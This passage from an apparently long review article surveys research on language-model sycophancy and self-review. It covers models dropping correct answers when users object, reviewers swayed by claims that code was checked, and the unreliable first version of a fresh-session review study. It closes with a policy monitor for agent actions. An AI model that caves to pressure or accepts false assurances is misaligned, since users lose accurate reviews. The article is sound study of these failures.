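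When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B followed the user less often when the view came first, by 14.3 to 33.1 points. Qwen3-4B followed it more often in one test, by 20.2 points, and showed no clear difference in the other. These are all small models, and the results don't support a general rule about timing, but they do suggest that a user who names a specific wrong answer will mislead a reviewer more than one who expresses a vague doubt.

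Incidental wording also affects how often a model gives way to an objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. A percentage from a single prompt template is therefore only a rough guide to how a model will behave in another review.

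### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages. They first pre-train it on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

Researchers initially attributed sycophancy to human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) described pairs of answers using 23 features and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favored truthful answers, so the evidence did not show that they simply prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed the claim further using three collections of such choices. The preferred answers validated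 the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. One test challenged the model's factual answers, another measured agreement with the user's opinions, and a third checked whether the model protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

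The test with factual answers most resembles a review. Yang and colleagues gave each rebuttal both after the model's answer and, in a fresh turn, before the question. They combine the results for the two placements, so the study does not show whether placement matters. The table gives the share of rebuttals that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
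|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The high figures after pre-training may reflect inconsistent answers rather than deference, because the test counts every change from right to wrong. On the other two tests, all three models became more sycophantic between pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

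The final versions also abandoned correct answers much more often on medical questions than on grade-school mathematics. Tülu 3 abandoned 71.9% of its correct medical answers and 24.6% of its correct mathematical ones. This may be because a model can rework a mathematics problem but can only check a user's medical claim against its memory. If so, a model reviewing code should be less likely to give in on a bug it can trace through the code than on a claim it can only recall.

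Yang and colleagues found that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. The examples in the two stages were about equally sycophantic by a measure taken from the models' internal activity. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but it may still contribute. By the same measure, the chosen answers in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Part of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so it may have passed on the effects of that training. Tsui also attributes the self-correction blind spot to the example conversations used in fine-tuning, but to their lack of assistants correcting themselves rather than to sycophancy.

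### Several rounds of objections

Users may object more than once. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) asked three models multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with up to seven messages that questioned it or pushed another view. When the messages took the form of feedback on the answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.2% by the seventh. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.3% after one message to 5.1% after seven. Random guessing among the ten options in Llama's test would have scored about 10%, so the messages evidently pushed the model away from right answers rather than just making it answer at random.

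Right answers were still more stable than wrong ones. In one test with Claude Haiku, right answers changed about 10% of the time at each message, while the rate for wrong answers rose to 50% by the fourth message. But if a model changes a right answer 10% of the time at each message and never changes back, it will still have the right answer after seven messages in only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also told the models not to agree with statements just because the user had made them, but this hardly helped. After seven messages asking whether it was sure, Llama's accuracy was 4.2% without the instruction and 2.9% with it. The models are small and old by current standards, and few users would object seven times to a correct finding. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a line in the prompt that tells the reviewer to be independent.

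### When the two pressures agree and when they conflict

A model's attachment to its own output favors keeping the work. The user's influence depends on what the user thinks of it.

Suppose the model has written the business-day function and told the user that it skips weekends. The user is pleased and asks for a final check. Both pressures now favor approval, and the Saturday error is likely to survive. None of the experiments above tested a pleased user, but Kumaran and colleagues came close when they showed Gemma its first answer together with agreeing advice from a supposed second model. They ran 2,000 questions at each of six levels of stated accuracy for the advice, and the model did not change a single answer, although they had set the difficulty so that about a quarter of the first answers would be wrong. Keeping an answer that another source supports is often reasonable, but here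 it left all of the model's errors uncorrected.

A pleased user can also influence a review without changing its verdict. The reviewer might mention the Saturday error but call it a minor point in otherwise excellent code. *FIGS* notes that SycEval misses cases like this, because it grades only whether the answer is correct.

When the user objects, a model's tendency to defer to the user conflicts with its tendency to keep its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that, after contrary advice, Gemma changed its answer less than half as often when that answer was visible. Keeping the first answer can preserve either correct work or a bug, depending on whether the objection is valid. For example, if the user complains that the function leaves out Sundays, a model that defers will change the test to `< 7` and make the function worse. If the user instead complains that a full week should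 count as 5 days, deferring leads to the right correction.

The effects of these pressures can also change during a review. Once the reviewer has reported the Saturday error, attachment to its own output gives it a reason to keep that finding, even if the user then defends the function. In a same-session review, the conversation also contains the model's earlier assurance that the function skips weekends, so by dropping the finding the model can agree with both the user and its own earlier statement. A reviewer in a new session has no such assurance to return to, so it might be harder to talk out of its findings, though these experiments did not test this.

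### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

Users often check a verdict by asking "are you sure?" The question can be a neutral request to look again or a polite way of disagreeing, so *Certainty robustness* (2026) tests it separately from outright contradiction. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Laban and colleagues in which the question alone changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. According to Kim and Khashabi, the same study found that overall accuracy always fell when the user disagreed without giving a reason.

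A change of verdict would still be useful if it happened mostly when the first verdict was wrong. When Kim and Khashabi asked models "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", the models gave up 64.5% of their wrong answers and 42.5% of their right ones. Suppose a reviewer has approved 100 functions, 20 of which contain a bug, and changes its verdicts at the same rates. It will withdraw 13 of the 20 bad approvals and 34 of the 80 good ones. Only 13 of its 47 withdrawals will be justified, and 7 of the 53 functions it still approves will contain a bug. Asking only "Are you sure?" would probably do worse, because in the experiment the user named the right answer whenever the model was wrong.

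Suppose the reviewer has approved the business-day function, which wrongly counts Saturdays, and the user asks "are you sure?" The reviewer might change its verdict because the function ignores public holidays. It would still have missed the Saturday bug, and it could have given the same reply about a correct version with `< 5`. If it stands by its approval instead, it may have checked the code again or merely repeated its first answer. One such reply is also weak evidence that the model would consistently stand by its answer. Gupta and colleagues took 20 replies to each question because a model that changes its answer a fifth of the time when questioned will usually appear not to change it at all in a single reply.

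The user would learn more by asking what the function returns for a week from Monday to Sunday, and why. That question does not suggest a verdict. If the reviewer traces the code correctly, it will answer 6, and the user can see that this is one day too many.

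## Whether a review in a new session finds more errors

A reviewer in a new session will not necessarily find more errors, even though the session removes the model's earlier approvals and a careful user can also leave out their own opinion. Only one published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Song described it in *Cross-Context Review* in March 2026 and reported a clear advantage for new sessions, but a second version of the paper later that year narrowed the claim considerably.

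### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each artifact, one for each of five error types. Song classed 30 of the 150 errors as critical, 60 as major and 60 as minor. One artifact, a calculator for Korean business days, contains the Saturday error from the earlier example. A tutorial on authentication uses the same key to sign two kinds of token that should have separate keys. One script credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

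Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the artifacts. Song ran four kinds of review three times each on all 30 artifacts, for a total of 360 reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer was meant to see |
|---|---|
| Fresh, artifact only | The artifact and a review prompt |
| Fresh, with request | The artifact, a review prompt and the request that produced the artifact |
| Same session, first pass | The production conversation, followed by a review prompt |
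| Same session, second pass | The production conversation, the first review and a prompt to check again |

Song (2026) reused these reviews in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and printed the intended prompts. The artifact-only and first-pass reviewers were meant to get the same prompt, which asked for errors under the five headings described earlier. The second-pass prompt thanked the model, suggested it might have missed something, and asked it to start again and focus on parts it had not pointed out before.

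### The corrected results

The table gives the results after Song's corrections. The last column compares each review with the artifact-only one.

| Review | F1 | Precision | Recall | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, artifact only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% | |
| Same session, first pass | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% | 0.26 |
| Fresh, with request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second pass | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 0.004 |

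Song scored each review separately and then averaged the scores, so the F1 in each row is not the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of review were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance, so Song adjusted the p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two and leaves the largest unchanged. After this adjustment, only the second pass differs significantly from the artifact-only review.

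The reviewer in the new session did not find more of the planted errors. The first-pass reviewer in the production session found 28.3% of them, and the artifact-only reviewer in the new session found 27.1%. Both averaged about 1.4 of the five errors per artifact. The artifact-only reviewer's small lead in F1 came from precision, and the precision figures are doubtful because real flaws that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

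The experiment was too noisy to rule out a modest advantage for either review, so the p-value of 0.26 does not show that the two are equally good.

### How the first version came to claim more

The first version reported an F1 of 28.6% for the artifact-only review and 24.6% for the first pass in the production session, with a p-value of 0.008. The F1 scores were averages over three runs, but the p-value came from run 1 alone. The table shows F1 in each run.

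| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first pass | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) |
| Fresh, with request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The artifact-only review scored 11.5 points higher than the first pass in run 1 and 3.6 points lower in run 2. It ranked third of the four in run 3. The first version nevertheless stated that the ranking was the same in all three runs.

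The artifact-only reviewer found 56 planted errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3, although the artifacts and the model were supposed to be the same each time. If the reviewer had the same chance of finding each error in every run, independently of the others, the count would typically vary by only five or six from its average. The fall from 56 to 29 suggests that something changed between the runs. A test on run 1 alone can't detect this because it shows only whether the lead was consistent across that run's 30 artifacts.

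For the corrected analysis, Song averaged each artifact's scores over the available runs and compared the averages with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the 30 differences by size and checks whether those favouring one review outweigh those favouring the other.

Song also excluded run 3 of the first-pass review. An audit had found that 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from the model. Because run 3 was the weakest of the three, excluding it raised the first-pass average from 24.6% to 27.1% and reduced the artifact-only review's lead from 4.0 points to 1.5.

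The conclusion is sensitive to this exclusion. With the doubtful run included, the unadjusted p-value for the comparison is 0.021 instead of 0.26, and Holm's method for three comparisons would raise it only to about 0.04. *When Does a Second Model Help?* corrects for nine comparisons, and after that correction only the second pass differs significantly from the artifact-only review, with or without the run. Excluding the run seems right, since a test of the model's reviews should not include text that the model may not have written. But the other same-model records are not much better documented. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp, and Song calls the remaining records unverified rather than clean.

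Some of the first version's more detailed claims also depended on the excluded run. Song had reported that the artifact-only reviewer found 40% of the critical errors and the first-pass reviewer 29%, with almost no difference for minor errors, and concluded that new sessions help most with the errors that matter most. Song had also said that code had the largest gain, at 4.7 points of F1, although the gain for documents was 6.3 according to the scores in the same paper. The original claim also appears in *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which describes the benefit of separate sessions as demonstrated.

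### Two changes at once

Even a reliable difference between the artifact-only review and the first pass would have been hard to interpret, because the artifact-only reviewer saw neither the conversation that produced the artifact nor the original request.

The fresh reviewer that saw the request makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of removing the conversation from the effect of withholding the request. It scored 23.8%, while the first-pass reviewer, which differed mainly in having the conversation, scored 27.1%. The artifact-only reviewer, which didn't see the request, scored 28.6%. Taken at face value, removing the conversation made the review worse, and withholding the request made it better. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between the artifact-only reviewer's own runs, so they are weak evidence for either effect. But they do count against the first version's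 explanation that the benefit came from separating the sessions.

The second-pass prompt may have skewed the one reliable result, because it told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A reviewer following this instruction might leave out errors it had already reported, and its second list would then score badly even if the two lists together were good. Counting both passes together is fairer to the second pass. In run 1, they matched 53 errors and the single artifact-only review matched 56, but that was the artifact-only reviewer's best run.

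### What the same-session reviewers actually received

Song ran the reviews through Claude Code's agent tool, which starts each reviewer as a separate process with its own context window. A same-session reviewer must therefore either receive the production conversation or produce the artifact itself first. Song did not record the prompts for the same-session reviewers, so nobody can check which method was used or how much of the conversation they saw.

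The intended prompt raises another doubt because it contained the artifact itself, even for same-session reviewers. The model had planted the errors in other sessions, so the same-session reviewer would have received the flawed version in a user's message, after a conversation in which the model had written the original. If the original was still in the context window, the reviewer could have found errors by comparing the two versions. In ordinary use, the user asks about the text in the model's own turn, and there is no clean copy to compare it with.

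The conversations that produced the artifacts were probably also short, because Song used fixed prompts. *Cross-Context Review* argues for new sessions partly because a working session may accumulate 50,000 or more tokens, but its experiment does not seem to have included sessions that long.

### Language, scoring and records

The reviewers did not all write in the same language. According to the first version, the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and both kinds of fresh reviewer wrote in English. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports instead that 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in run 1 were in English and the other reviews were mostly in Korean. Song had argued that language could not fully explain the advantage, because the fresh reviewers with the request had also used English and had done worse. That argument fails if those reviewers mostly used Korean.

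The language difference could have favoured either side. The model may reason better in English, which would have helped the artifact-only reviewer. But the scoring program compared keywords in each finding with a Korean description of the planted error, so a correct finding in English could have earned less credit.

The program also gave a finding 3 points for naming the exact line of a planted error, and a match required only 2, so the right line number was enough by itself. A reviewer that criticized a variable name on the line with the Saturday error would have received credit for finding the error. Song did not check the matches by hand.

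The records are also incomplete. Song had planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API but ran out of credits and switched to the agent tool. The session that launched the reviewers then transcribed their findings into result files, and Song has no raw output to check the transcriptions against. *Cross-Context Review* defines one of the five error types as text that a reader could misinterpret, while *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes the same type as a gap in recoverability.

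Song is the only author of both papers, and neither has been peer reviewed. But Song found and published many of these problems, including the ones that removed the main result. The corrected experiment provides little support for the claim that new sessions find more errors, but it is too weak to refute it.

### Rating a patch and searching a document

Song found a small difference, while Khullar and colleagues found much larger effects when models rated identical items inside and outside the conversation. The two experiments used different tasks, so the results may not conflict.

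In a rating task, the user points to one patch and asks for a score, so leniency can change the result directly. In a search, the reviewer has to notice an error before it can excuse it:

```
recall = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported
```

Suppose a reviewer notices 30% of the errors in a long document. In a new session it reports 95% of the errors it notices, but in the session that produced the document it reports only 80%. Its recall is then 28.5% in the new session and 24% in the production session, a difference of 4.5 points that an experiment as noisy as Song's could easily miss. If the reviewer noticed every error, the same difference in reporting would reduce recall by 15 points, from 95% to 80%.

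Song's same-session reviewers also showed little sign of leniency. In the first version's averages, which include the doubtful run, the first-pass reviewer listed 4.8 findings per artifact and the artifact-only reviewer listed 4.5. A lenient reviewer should have listed fewer. The prompt may explain the lack of leniency, because it asked for errors under five headings, and a model can list errors without deciding whether the work as a whole is acceptable.

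The two reviewers also found mostly the same errors. Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. If one review finds errors A, B and C and the other finds B, C and D, the similarity is 2 / 4 = 50%. The similarity was 59.9% between an artifact-only review and a first-pass review, 52.2% between two artifact-only reviews and 61.8% between two first-pass reviews. Changing the session therefore changed the set of errors found about as much as repeating the same kind of review did.

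### Leniency and the ability to tell good work from bad

A reviewer that rejects more work is not necessarily better at recognising faults. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate the two using signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before it rejects something. The usual measure of sensitivity is

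```
d′ = z(share of flawed work rejected) − z(share of sound work rejected)
```

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer that rejects 50% of flawed work and 10% of sound work has a d′ of about 1.3. So does one that rejects 74% of flawed work and 26% of sound work. The second is stricter, but it is no better at telling the two apart.

If a shared conversation affected only the criterion for rejecting work, a new session would produce more rejections of both correct and incorrect work. Khullar and colleagues found that the ratings also separated passing patches from failing ones less well when the patch was in the model's own turn. But their baseline reviewer also saw the issue that the patch was meant to fix, so the closest match in Song's experiment is the fresh reviewer with the request. That reviewer scored lower than the first-pass reviewer.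 The two results therefore conflict even when the fresh reviewer has the same kind of information.

The origin of the errors may partly explain this. The bias in the ratings was strongest for work that the reviewing model had just generated, and often disappeared for work from elsewhere. Song's errors came from separate sessions, and the intended prompt presented them in a user's message. A reviewer might well defend a mistake that it had just reasoned its way into, but readily criticise one that somebody had inserted afterwards. Song's experiment may therefore understate how much a shared conversation harms the review of a model's real mistakes.

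Chen and colleagues show that information about how the work was produced does not always make a reviewer lenient. They asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and when it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that showed the problem. Some versions added an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its answer. In the most elaborate account, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

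Across 4,551 judgements, the models rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the bad recommendations, whichever account they saw. The longer accounts made some models stricter. The most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of good recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%, while the two Claude models barely changed. The reviewers had no stake in the work and did not have to search a long document for the evidence, and their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Under these conditions, reading the producer's claims did not make them miss errors, so the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found probably requires more than exposure to a favourable account.

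The case for a new session is therefore strongest when the reviewer must judge a particular item, such as whether to merge a patch or how risky an action is. A new session has not been proven to help when the user wants to find more errors in a document.

### Natural errors and newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated Song's comparison, with either planted or naturally occurring errors, and no newer model seems to have been tested this way. Song does describe one case with natural errors, in which a new session reviewed a draft of *Cross-Context Review* and found 15. Another new session later found 10 more in the references, including invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries. Song did not measure how many errors a same-session review would have found in that draft, so the case shows only that new sessions can find real errors.

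Two related studies compared how models answer questions or solve tasks in old and new contexts. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), several models each attempted 48 tasks with and without their own earlier replies in context. A model succeeded only without the replies in 34 cases and only with them in 5. Mistral-7B, a small open model, tended to keep asking for more information when its earlier replies were included, but answered when they were left out.

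*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) concerns conversations in which a user had pressed a false claim. Asking the model to verify its answer within the conversation restored its normal performance in 3 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. A user's retraction of the claim, or an instruction to start afresh, did so in only 2. Deleting the history worked in all 14, but this was nearly guaranteed, because it returned the model to the conditions that defined its normal performance. The other remedies' failures are more informative, since they suggest that telling a model to "ignore what I said earlier" is a poor substitute for a new session. Neither study tested reviews, however.

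Agents can catch many of their own errors without a new session. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how well ten agents checked their solutions to command-line tasks. On average, the agents detected 61.4% of their wrong solutions, and when they reported an error, they were right 92.7% of the time. The study does not show how many of the wrong solutions they missed would have been caught by a reviewer in a new session.

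Studies of code review with newer models also suggest that noticing the error is the hard part. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 5, the reviewing agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, the agent criticised the right file but missed the bug, so less leniency would not have helped much there. In many of the failures, finding the bug required knowledge that was missing from the code change, such as how the rest of the repository or an outside library worked.

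*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that ten models found in whole repositories with those the maintainers had fixed. An agent auditing an entire repository found under 1% of the fixed bugs. Dividing the repository into small sets of files, with a separate session for each, raised recall roughly tenfold. The best configuration still found only 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and no configuration had a precision above 8.1%. Most of the agents' other findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, which is a further reason to distrust precision when the experimenter has only a partial list of errors.

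New sessions helped in *PROBE* because each reviewer had less to search, not because the sessions hid who had written the code. A user with a large artifact may therefore gain more by splitting it among several new sessions than by moving all of it to one.

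## What to show the reviewer

A user who opens a new session for a review has to decide what to copy into it. The reviewer needs the work itself, and the user can add the original request, the author's reasoning, the author's claims about the work, or the whole conversation that produced it. Any of these additions may contain a fact the reviewer needs, but may also push the reviewer towards a verdict before it has read the work.

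### The artifact alone

A reviewer that sees only the business-day function has no earlier verdict to agree with. It can check whether the code matches its docstring and how it handles unusual inputs, but it has to guess which days the user counts as business days.

A code change also depends on the program around it, so the user has to decide how much of that program to include. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested how the amount of context affected eight models' reviews, using a collection of 350 code changes from GitHub. The models had to find the issues that human reviewers had raised. The shortest prompt contained the change, a summary and a few details about it. A longer prompt added information about how the surrounding code runs and behaves, and the longest also described the tests. The models found 15% to 31% of the issues with the shortest prompt, and all eight did worse each time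 the prompt grew.

Much of the loss came from issues that a reviewer can understand only by looking at unchanged code in the same file. The longer prompts should have made these issues easier to find. Kumar suggests that the extra material diluted the models' attention. But the longest prompt had only about 2,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the shortest, so length seems an unlikely cause. The choice or layout of the added material may matter more.

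Other studies of code review also suggest that the choice of material matters. *AACR-Bench* (2026) analyses failures in which a search tool had fetched code with little bearing on the change. The reviewers then did about as well as with no extra code, and reliably caught only problems such as spelling and style errors. Agents that looked up code when they needed it had an advantage. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), which covers 1,438 reviews, found that well-chosen context helped. Merging the findings from reviews with and without that context covered even more issues.

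### The original request

The original request shows the reviewer what the work is for. It may also narrow the review, since a reviewer that checks the work against the stated requirements may overlook a flaw they don't cover.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song measured the effect of withholding the request from the reviewer. The study used the 30 artifacts from *Cross-Context Review* and three models from other developers. Song ranks GPT-5.4 as top-tier, Gemini 2.5 Pro as capable and Gemini 2.5 Flash as lightweight. Each model reviewed every artifact three times with the request and three times without it.

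| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without request | Change in points | Change if failed calls score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | -0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Song did not test any of these changes for statistical significance, and the last column shows how fragile they are. Fourteen calls crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and eight were Flash reviews without the request. Song left the failed calls out of the main analysis, which is reasonable because a failed call is not a review, but scoring them as reviews that found nothing removes most of Flash's gain.

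Without the request, all three models found slightly more of the planted errors, and their precision fell by about one point. The effect also varied widely between types of artifact. Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. With only ten artifacts of each type, these differences could be chance, but they are a reason not to apply the average to code.

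The prompt with the request also told the reviewer that an AI had produced the artifact, while the other prompt did not mention where it came from. The same-model reviewers in *Cross-Context Review* had also scored lower with the request, but that comparison was just as noisy.

The kind of error planted in the experiment probably matters more than any of this. The planted errors included many wrong facts and contradictions, which a reviewer can find without knowing what the user asked for. But a reviewer can't tell whether counting Saturdays is a mistake unless it knows which days the courier works. A possible gain of 2 or 3 points is a poor reason to hide a requirement that the artifact has to meet.

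### The author's reasoning

An author's reasoning can expose a mistake that is hard to see in the finished work. Suppose that before the code, the model wrote that Python numbers the days from 1 to 7, so `< 6` keeps Monday to Friday. A reviewer that knows the numbering starts at 0 will see both the error and its cause. But if the reviewer doesn't check that first step, it may repeat the author's mistake and accept the code, because the rest of the reasoning follows from it.

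No study seems to have directly compared reviews with and without the author's reasoning. The closest evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested how well models find errors planted in chains of reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest to detect, and the result depended heavily on the prompt. Models caught 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the kinds of error, and in both cases they raised false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt aimed at missing steps, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound chains. A user who includes the reasoning should therefore ask the reviewer to look for missing steps as one of several kinds of error.

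The reviewer can also check the facts behind the reasoning without reading the reasoning itself. Dhuliawala et al. (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which they first released in 2023. The model works in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
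4. It revises the draft where the answers contradict it.

Dhuliawala et al. tried several versions of the third step. In the factored version, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. For the business-day function, one question might be "What does Python's `weekday()` return for a Saturday?" A model that answers 5 can then compare its answer with the `< 6` in the code and notice the problem. Dhuliawala et al. reported that the method reduced false statements in lists based on Wikidata, in answers to closed-book questions and in longer texts.

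The method misses the error if no question covers how Python numbers the days, and the model that wrote the code may have no reason to generate that question. The answers may also be wrong if the model lacks the knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this by answering the questions from retrieved documents and fetching more when confidence is low. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains the model to write the draft, the question and a second answer as one sequence. That is simpler to run, but the draft presumably stays in the model's context while it writes the second answer.

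### Claims about quality

A production session often contains statements such as "this has been tested" or "the function skips weekends". A reviewer could check these statements or accept them as true. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar statements affect models that look for security flaws, changing only the text around the code.

The study covered eight models and three sets of code: 435 flawed C and C++ samples, each paired with a sound counterpart, and flawed samples in Python (970) and Java (1,242). Shahriar and colleagues varied three kinds of information, each with two wordings:

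- Reputation: the author was either a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In the other wording, the author was either a long-standing contributor or a first-time one.
- Framing: the prompt mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the cost of missing a flaw. In the other wording, it asked the model either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify violations.
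- Earlier verdict: an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. In the other wording, the code either had or had not passed the checks that precede a merge.

Each pair has a reassuring version and an alarming one. The table shows the percentage of flawed C and C++ samples each model flagged with the alarming version minus the percentage it flagged with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more with the reassuring version.

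| Model | Reputation: job | Reputation: contributions | Framing: consequences | Framing: task | Verdict: safe or vulnerable | Verdict: checks passed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 40.9 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 11.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
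| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 | -9.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | -4.4 | 1.1 | 21.5 | 11.5 | -9.3 | -0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.7 | -0.4 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

Framing affected every model in the same direction. Averaged over the three sets of code, the gap was 33.2% of a model's recall with a neutral prompt, compared with 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for reputation. The author's reputation hardly changed the totals for the three commercial models, but it could still change which samples a model flagged. When the author was a senior engineer instead of a junior one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped flagging 12 flawed samples and started flagging 15 others.

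The alarming versions raised false alarms almost exactly as much as detections, so these gaps do not mean that the reviews were better. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the text around the code changed the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. For example, GPT 5.2 passed nine flawed samples when the prompt was neutral and when the author was junior. It flagged all nine when the author was a senior security engineer, but correctly described the actual flaw in only two.

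The models were also poor at the task. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on the C and C++ samples, half of which were flawed, so flagging samples at random would have been about as precise. A reviewer that can't tell flawed code from sound code has little to go on besides the surrounding text, so models that are better at the task might be harder to sway.

Asking the models to identify violations raised recall by an average of 16.1 points over the neutral prompt, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5. A remark about the benefit of recognising safe code and avoiding delays lowered recall by 25.4 points, so a review request is better without one. Only 14 of the 48 combinations of model and wording had a version that raised detections more than false alarms. All 14 involved open models, and the largest net gain was 3.6 points. A user who asks for violations should therefore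 expect more false alarms and have a quick way to dismiss them.

The earlier verdicts are the closest thing to an author's assurance that Shahriar and colleagues tested. Compared with the neutral prompt, saying that an automated analysis had marked the code safe lowered recall by 18.4 points for Qwen3 Coder Next and 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The vaguer statement that the code had passed its checks lowered recall by 4.6 and 2.3 points. A reviewer might trust an author's claim less than an automated analysis.

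A false account of the checks had no such effect with Chen and colleagues' restaurant recommendations, perhaps because the evidence of an error was always visible. In the security study, earlier verdicts had more effect on flaws that a reviewer has to reason out, such as a division by zero (16.8 points), than on flaws with a recognisable pattern (10.5 points). An assurance probably does the most harm when it is hardest for the reviewer to check.

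The user can keep the subject of a claim by turning the claim into a question. For example, "the function skips weekends" can become "what does the function return for a single Saturday?" Information about the author is easier to leave out, because the reviewer rarely needs it. Explicit authorship labels hardly changed the ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected, but reputation clearly affected the open models here.

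### The whole dialogue

Whether work is right or wrong can depend on what somebody said earlier. For example, an airline's agent may need the customer's explicit agreement before it books a flight, and the booking command looks the same with or without that agreement. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore gives its reviewer the conversation.

PolicyGuard intercepts every action that would change a record, such as a booking or a cancellation. A second model reads the conversation so far, the company's policy and a checklist made from that policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either lets the action through or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. It is instructed to trust only values that the agent has looked up in the company's systems, not the customer's claims about them.

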